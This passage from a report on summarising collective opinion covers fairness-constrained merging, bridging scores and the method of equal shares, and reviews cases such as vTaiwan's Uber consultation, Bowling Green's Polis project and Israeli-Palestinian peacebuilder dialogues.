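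AURORA accepts a merge only if the collective list of top options stays within set limits. The gap in average satisfaction between women and men may grow by at most 0.1 points. The list's variety and the share of it that each gender rates highly may each fall by at most 0.05. On a dataset of film ratings from 943 people, the method stopped merging at 471 nodes.

Cissé and Mouhoub illustrate the problem with one woman and three men who rate three films:

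| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5 | 2 | |
| Man 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Man 2 | | 4 | 5 |
| Man 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Films 2 and 3 have the highest averages. If a missing rating counts as 0, the woman's satisfaction with this pair is (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the men's average is 26/6, or 4.33, a gap of 3.33. With films 1 and 2, her satisfaction is 3.5 and the men's average is 2.83, a gap of 0.67.

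Counting unseen films as worthless is a serious weakness, because the woman might have loved film 3. It also produces strange results. In the film dataset, ranking by average score had almost no gender gap, apparently because it picked films that hardly anyone of either gender had rated.

The smaller network roughly preserves the measures that the limits protect, but it loses individual ratings and any disagreement within a node. If the rule that ranks the options then counts each node once, people with common views also lose influence, because they are the easiest to merge. The limits protect only the two groups the analyst has named, so a minority that includes both men and women could disappear into larger nodes without breaking any limit.

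AURORA's benefits were mixed. For lists of ten films, it had a gender gap of 0.42, compared with 0.45 for Borda points and 0.16 for a simpler method that reorders Borda's top 40 to make the list fairer. On a larger dataset of 6,040 people, the simpler method beat AURORA on both the gap and variety. AURORA also took about four seconds on the smaller dataset, while Borda took less than one second on the full data. A network of 471 averaged people isn't much easier to read than one of 943 real people, so AURORA seems more useful as a step inside other software than as a summary for a council.

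### Rules that people can check

A short list of statements may still be hard to understand if nobody knows why those statements were chosen. Hafid and colleagues point out that platforms typically don't make the choices behind their selection rules clear to participants.

The main argument for a simple rule is that people can check and contest it. If a council builds its short list with the greedy method, any resident with the vote matrix can repeat the count, and residents who think the rule is unfair can point to the step they think is wrong. This is much harder when the result depends on estimates of missing votes, a map and a clustering algorithm. Even with the Polis code and the exported votes, Gelauff could not reproduce who was in which group.

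Publishing code and data does not always let others rerun an analysis. X publishes both for Community Notes, but it keeps only the latest release online, and that release is smaller than earlier ones. Andreou and Sirivianos therefore warn that nobody can rerun their full analysis from the current public data.

For these reasons, a slightly less accurate rule may be the better choice if the people affected can follow it. Respondents in the participatory budgeting survey mentioned earlier seemed to lean this way, but they were answering a general question, which did not test whether they understood or trusted a particular summary.

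Total approval is the easiest rule to explain, but someone who understands it could still miss the 34 residents it leaves out on the riverside road. An organiser who chooses a simple summary should therefore publish a figure for what it leaves out, such as the number of people who approve nothing on the list or the average distance to the nearest representative ranking.

Organisers also don't always have to choose between accuracy and openness, because some results are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the best list under proportional approval voting is NP-hard, but anyone with the vote matrix can calculate a proposed list's score. A resident who finds a list with a higher score has a valid objection, and the council can confirm it without knowing how either list was found. Similarly, a critic of a set of representative rankings only has to produce another set with a smaller total distance.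 An organiser can therefore use complicated software to search for a summary, as long as the standard for judging it is simple and the votes are public.

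## Use in public decisions, peacebuilding and budgets

Even an accurate summary affects a decision only if the decision-makers act on it. In the best-documented public uses, officials have usually asked for people's views but made the decision themselves. The main exception is participatory budgeting, where the residents' vote decides which projects get money.

### Uber in Taiwan

vTaiwan grew out of the Sunflower Movement, the 2014 protests in which students occupied Taiwan's parliament. A community of programmers and activists called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") set it up so that anyone could help to work out new regulations. The plan was for each issue to pass from an online discussion to a face-to-face meeting and then into law.

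In 2015 people used the platform to discuss whether UberX, a service in which people carry passengers in their own cars, should have to obey the same laws as taxis and rental cars. In the original prompt, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), the organisers promised only to ask the transport ministry for a response and then decide whether to open the next stage, not to carry out the result. They also wrote that the aim was not to count heads, and that many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point.

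Nearly 2,000 people took part, according to Small and colleagues. The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach men and women in different parts of the country. Moderators kept 98 of the statements and removed the rest as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The analysis covered the 1,238 people who cast at least seven votes.

The two opinion groups, for and against Uber, disagreed about whether taxi drivers have bad manners, but both thought taxi services could improve. They also disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both wanted fair rules and liability insurance for drivers. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed these points of agreement, because they depended on how participants worded the statements.

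Transport researchers then joined a face-to-face consultation on 27 August 2015 (transcript at archive.tw, 2015). In December the ministry sent the cabinet a draft reform that would allow a second kind of taxi, bookable in advance, with no required colour or roof sign. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that the ministry had first studied similar laws in Malaysia and Singapore. In a later meeting, also transcribed on archive.tw, one speaker credited the 2015 consultation with creating the "e-taxi", which may charge more than the meter at busy times but never less.

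Relations with Uber itself got worse. In December 2016 the ministry told the Taipei Times that Uber should use licensed taxi drivers, and that the government did not need to write new laws for companies like Uber. The same month, parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million (about $780,000), which Fortune (2016) described as the highest in the world for such services. Uber called the increase "a rushed decision, taken without consultation".

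Uber later returned by working with rental-car companies. About two years after that, the ministry proposed new rules for rental cars. Uber complained in *Government Must Bear Responsibility for Changing Rules* that the official 60-day consultation was open to the taxi industry but not to rental-car drivers, passengers or platforms. After several months of talks, Uber agreed to supply its technology to taxi fleets under the government's "Multi Purpose Taxi" scheme.

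This outcome fits what the two opinion groups had agreed on, since Uber ended up inside a regulated taxi system. But it is also close to what the ministry already wanted. According to the Taipei Times, the ministry's main demands in December 2016 were that Uber accept regulation, pay tax and pay for insurance. Small and colleagues count Taiwan among the places where Polis directly affected legislation. The e-taxi is the best evidence for this, but it is fairly weak evidence because nobody knows what the ministry would have proposed without the consultation. The consultation probably made a compromise easier to defend, but it clearly did not settle the conflict.

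Taiwan has since used Polis on subjects including Airbnb, online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. By 2021 Polis was also part of vTaiwan's successor, a platform called Join. Half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed to it, though subscribing doesn't mean taking part. vTaiwan was still running in December 2024, but its consultation on AI drew about a twentieth as many online voters as its consultation on Uber.

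### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, expects its population to grow by a third over the next 20 years. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, residents of the county and its main city, Bowling Green, used Polis to suggest what the area should be like in 2050. *We Asked. You answered* (2025), by Innovation Engine, the local strategy firm that helped to run the project, reports 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. Participants cast an average of about 131 votes each, roughly four times the median in the conversations Gelauff collected.

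The participants submitted about 4,000 ideas, far too many for county leaders to read. Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, used a language model to sort them into topics and write summaries. Innovation Engine marked every summary the model wrote and advised people to verify the conclusions before basing decisions on them. It also published the full data.

County leaders were free to ignore the result. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, told the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that he was pleased by the level of consensus, and that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. Project volunteers used the ideas to prepare a vision document, which they delivered in April 2026.

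The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that planning staff then re-sorted the votes to match the chapters of the county's comprehensive plan, which guides land use, and calculated an index of consensus for each subject. They are now drafting goals with volunteers and have scheduled more meetings and surveys from August to the end of 2026. The finished plan is due by the end of 2027.

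The votes have therefore clearly influenced planning documents, but it is too early to say whether they will change what gets built. Several more people will interpret them first, and officials can drop ideas they dislike at each step. Still, the county spent months fitting a million votes into its planning categories, which suggests it wanted more than publicity.

### Engaged California

California consulted people online after the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025 in Los Angeles. In the first phase, from March to 16 May, people affected by the fires rated how important it was to discuss each of ten topics, according to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*. In the second, they discussed possible measures and ranked them.

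Most of the programme's potential participants did not contribute. More than 8,000 people had signed up, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Newsom calls on fire survivors to help shape rebuilding*. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports that more than 3,000 people were invited and a little over 900 contributed. They wrote more than 1,300 comments and compared 19 options.

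The project produced an action plan for state and local officials, who had no duty to carry it out. The California Office of Data and Innovation, which ran the project, said the plan's priorities included setting up special teams to help residents get building permits and creating a directory of grants, loans and aid programmes. In a 2026 opinion article, Marino and Weinberg claimed that the plan was "visibly shaping decisions" on burying power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits.

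Jeffery Marino directs the programme, so this is not independent evidence. Any government would probably have considered these measures after such a fire. To show that the plan mattered, officials would have to point to something they did differently because of it, such as moving money from one item to another.

Micah Weinberg also assessed the pilot for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). He credits it with tying public input to concrete recommendations, but writes that political culture will change only if the public repeatedly sees its views influence policy. That is a reasonable standard, and one pilot can't meet it. California has since begun a second, statewide deliberation.

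### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations that work for peace in the region, ran a series of online dialogues. More than 100 of its peacebuilders took part. Konya and colleagues, who helped to run the process, call it a case study and not research.

The organisers treated the participants as three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Dividing them into only Israelis and Palestinians would have risked marginalising the third group. Each group first held its own dialogue, and then all three held a joint one. The group that went first had to start without any sign of goodwill from the others. The organisers asked the Israeli Jews to do this because of the imbalance of power between the sides.

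All four dialogues followed the same steps:

1. Participants anonymously answered open questions and voted on Remesh, and a model predicted the missing votes.
2. The organisers picked out answers with a high bridging score, measured by either the lowest approval rate or the Community Notes method.
3. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series listed the separate ideas in these answers and wrote a clear statement for each, keeping the participants' own words where possible.
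4. Native speakers compared the drafts with the original answers, and representatives of the groups revised them until they thought them fair.
5. Participants voted on every final statement. This vote used no predictions and no AI.

Between dialogues, a small group of Israelis and Palestinians discussed the results and prepared the next set of questions. Representatives from each side also reviewed the questions, the draft statements and the final figures.

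The organisers tested several versions of the drafting step and asked native speakers to choose the best statements without knowing which version had produced them. The reviewers always preferred statements from a model given instructions and examples in their own language. The separate dialogues therefore used Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic throughout. The joint dialogue added English and relied on machine translation while it was live.

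#### From separate to joint dialogues

In the separate dialogues, participants named actions they would not take themselves and actions they would not accept from the other side. Some of these "red lines" matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they should not talk of deporting Palestinians. Konya and colleagues found a related commitment from the other side for each side's top three demands, but they stress that the paired statements were not equivalent.

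One red line for Israeli Jews was any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. Some people in the discussion that followed worried that this would rule out talking about why the attack happened. They agreed that nobody could justify the attack, meaning claim that it was morally right, but that people could explain what caused it. They reached this solution by talking after they had read the summary, not by using a formula.

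About 120 people joined the final dialogue. The organisers chose its topics by asking what the alliance could do with the answers. It already lobbied governments, and its members already spoke to the public, so the participants wrote five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region:

| Statement (shortened) | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|
| **To world leaders** | |
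| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| Create an international fund for a long-term solution | 93% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% |
| Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| **To people in the region** | |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
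| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

Participants also ranked the statements. In one of the counts, a statement earned 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. The organisers averaged the scores within each group and then averaged the three results, so a large group had no more influence than a small one. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88, as it would if 76% of people ranked it first and 24% second. The other four demands scored between 0.27 and 0.33.

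Only first place was clear. The demand to recognise both sides' trauma came last under the points system, but second under another count that repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first-place rankings.

#### What the final vote can show

The vote is good evidence that these people supported these statements. Everyone voted directly, so errors in the language model's output or the vote predictions could not have inflated the figures. The dialogues also show that such a process can run during a war, in three languages, without breaking down, which many people involved had doubted beforehand.

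Without a control group, the case can't show that the process created the agreement. The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and many of them may have supported a ceasefire and the release of the hostages from the start. In a fair test, they would have voted on similar statements before the first dialogue. The organisers could also have assigned some people at random to an ordinary drafting committee. Konya and colleagues estimate that the language model reduced months of negotiation over wording to a few hours, but they had no committee to compare it with.

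Agreement was high partly because the organisers put forward only ideas that already seemed to have support on all sides. They published only statements meant for the outside world, with no separate figures for each group. This protected participants and the peace effort, but outsiders can't see where the groups still disagreed.

Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more easily on bland statements than on specific ones. Agreeing to "recognise both sides' trauma" commits people to little. The least popular of the ten statements, on occupation and settlements, is also one of the most politically demanding, though its support was still high at 84%. Ten statements are too few to settle the question, which Dong and colleagues studied with larger datasets.

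The participants had no power over any government. The alliance turned the five demands into a joint letter for its advocacy work, and Konya and colleagues report no government decision resulting from it. The process seems to have helped a divided network find a common position, but no one has documented that it helped stop the fighting.

### The method of equal shares

In participatory budgeting, a town usually ranks the projects by votes and, going down the list, funds each one it can still afford. This greedy method can spend all the money on projects supported by one part of the population. In *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron propose dividing the budget equally among the voters and spending each voter's share only on projects that voter supports.

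*Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, on the method's website, has an example with 11 voters and €1,100:

| Project | Cost | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bike path | €700 | 7 |
| Outdoor gym | €400 | 6 |
| Park | €250 | 5 |
| Playground | €200 | 4 |
| Children's library | €100 | 3 |

The greedy count funds the bike path and the gym, which use up the budget. All the gym's supporters also support the bike path, so the other four voters get nothing. The method of equal shares works differently:

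1. Each voter receives €100.
2. The bike path has the most votes. Its seven supporters pay €100 each and have nothing left.
3. The gym now has no supporters with money, and the park has only two. The playground has four, who pay €50 each.
4. Three of those four also support the library. They pay €33.33 each.
5. Nobody can afford the gym or the park, so the process ends.

All 11 voters get at least one project they voted for. Supporters who can't pay a full share pay what they have left, and each counts as a fraction of a vote when the method compares projects. For example, if the others pay €10 each and one person has only €5 left, that person counts as half a vote.

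The result can be sensitive to small changes. Suppose one voter switches from the bike path to the gym. The bike path's six remaining supporters have only €600 between them, which is too little to fund it, even though more than half of the voters still want it. The method now funds the gym, the park and the playground, so one changed vote has replaced two of the three winning projects. The greedy count would still fund the bike path and the gym.

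The method can also leave money unspent, as it did with €100 in the first example. Organisers usually avoid this by running it with a larger imaginary budget, chosen so that the winning projects still fit within the real one.

### Results in three towns

The method's website lists three elections under *Election Results*, all from 2023:

| | Wieliczka, Poland | Aarau, Switzerland | Świecie, Poland |
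|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,800 | 2,553 |
| Budget | 1,000,000 złoty | 50,000 francs | 1,070,000 złoty |
| Projects funded | 30 of 64 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 22 |
| Ballot | Approve any number | Divide 10 points among at least 3 | Approve at least 3 |

Wieliczka came first, with a vote on environmental projects. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, applied both rules to the same ballots:

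| | Equal shares | Greedy count |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters with none of their projects funded | 18% | 28% |
| Funded projects per voter, among those they chose | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The method funded 11 other projects, mostly cheaper ones, in place of four that the greedy count would have funded. The greedy count would have left the south of the municipality with no projects. The team includes the inventors of the method, so it had a reason to choose flattering measures. But the share of voters who get nothing is an obvious measure, and the difference of 10 percentage points represents about 660 people.

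The comparison assumes that people would have voted the same way under both rules, which may not be true. About half of Wieliczka's voters chose only one project, and voters who know that unspent money is lost have a good reason to choose more. Among people who chose at least two, 9% got none of their choices funded, compared with 15% under the greedy count.

One project that cost 50,000 złoty lost because its supporters had only 49,998 złoty left, even though each voter's imaginary share had grown from about 151 to 313 złoty. Other rules also produce near misses, but a loss is harder to explain when a project's supporters had spent their shares on a flowering meadow than when the project got fewer votes. The organisers published the full calculation and wrote explanations for several of the losing projects.

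Aarau put a lot of effort into explaining the method beforehand, and told people that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, every district got a project. The greedy count would have funded only projects for the whole city or its central district.

Świecie learned from Wieliczka and required voters to choose at least three projects. It also excluded any project whose share of voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. According to *Świecie 2023*, one project would have cost 48.2% of the budget, so it needed votes from 16.1% of voters, but it got 14.7%.

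It is hard to say how far the method of equal shares has spread since 2023, but it is now easy to check which projects it would fund. In 2026 Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting data from 30 cities, added a tool that compares the official winners of many elections with the winners under equal shares. A resident who suspects that the greedy count neglects their district can now test this with real votes.

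### Who took part

None of the processes above used a random sample, but We the People, a national follow-up to Bowling Green on the same kind of platform, tried to. Its organisers told PBS that they had chosen about 2,500 Americans at random and matched them to the population by age, race, party and other traits.

The 7,890 people who took part in Bowling Green were volunteers, and the project stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how well they represented the county. The Warren County Clerk's *Cumulative Results Report* (2024) records 57,435 ballots in the November 2024 election. If all the participants voted in that election and exactly 80% of them supported the riverfront project, support among all 57,435 voters could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on what the others thought. The true figure is probably not at either extreme, but even with a million votes from volunteers,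 narrowing the range requires some assumption about the people who didn't take part.

Self-selection does more damage when officials quote a percentage as the view of the public than when they are looking for ideas or objections. Volunteers can find good ideas and warn officials about objections even if they aren't representative of the public. Taiwan's Uber consultation, for example, needed taxi drivers more than a perfect cross-section of the population, and the organisers made a special effort to invite them.

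Participatory budgets have a similar problem. The method of equal shares protects minorities among voters, but people who don't vote get no share of the money. Ordinary elections also give non-voters no say, and people may accept this more readily when everyone knows in advance that the vote will decide something.

### Mathematics or political commitment

| Process | Who held the power to decide | What followed |
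|---|---|---|
| Uber in Taiwan | Ministry and parliament | New taxi category, but also much higher fines |
| Bowling Green | County leaders | Vision document, with a plan due in 2027 |
| Engaged California | State and local officials | Action plan with some claimed influence |
| Peacebuilders | Governments that had not asked for advice | Joint letter |
| Wieliczka | Voters, through an agreed rule | 30 funded projects |

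The four advisory processes used very different methods but faced the same main obstacle. Small and colleagues quote another team's view that the key difficulty is turning opinions from such a platform into policy. Better clustering would not have stopped Taiwan's parliament from raising the fines, and a better bridging score would not have given the peacebuilders influence over a government. California, which used ordinary ratings and rankings, has about as strong a claim to have influenced officials as the places that used Polis.

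Wieliczka is different because the town had agreed to fund whatever the rule selected, which ensured that residents' votes would lead to projects. The mathematics clearly affected whose projects were funded, since 11 of the 30 winners would have lost under the greedy count.

The binding votes were about small sums, which may be why the towns agreed to be bound by them. Aarau committed only 50,000 francs, and Wieliczka's million złoty was worth about €220,000. Town officials had also checked Wieliczka's projects before they reached the ballot. Governments seem less willing to bind themselves on a national transport law, and they may have good reason, since volunteers on a website are not accountable to anyone.

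These cases probably make the record look better than it is. Organisers have little reason to write a report about a consultation that was ignored, and most of the accounts above come from people who ran the process or invented the method. Officials could make future cases easier to judge by stating beforehand what they will do with the result and publishing a reason afterwards for each recommendation they reject.
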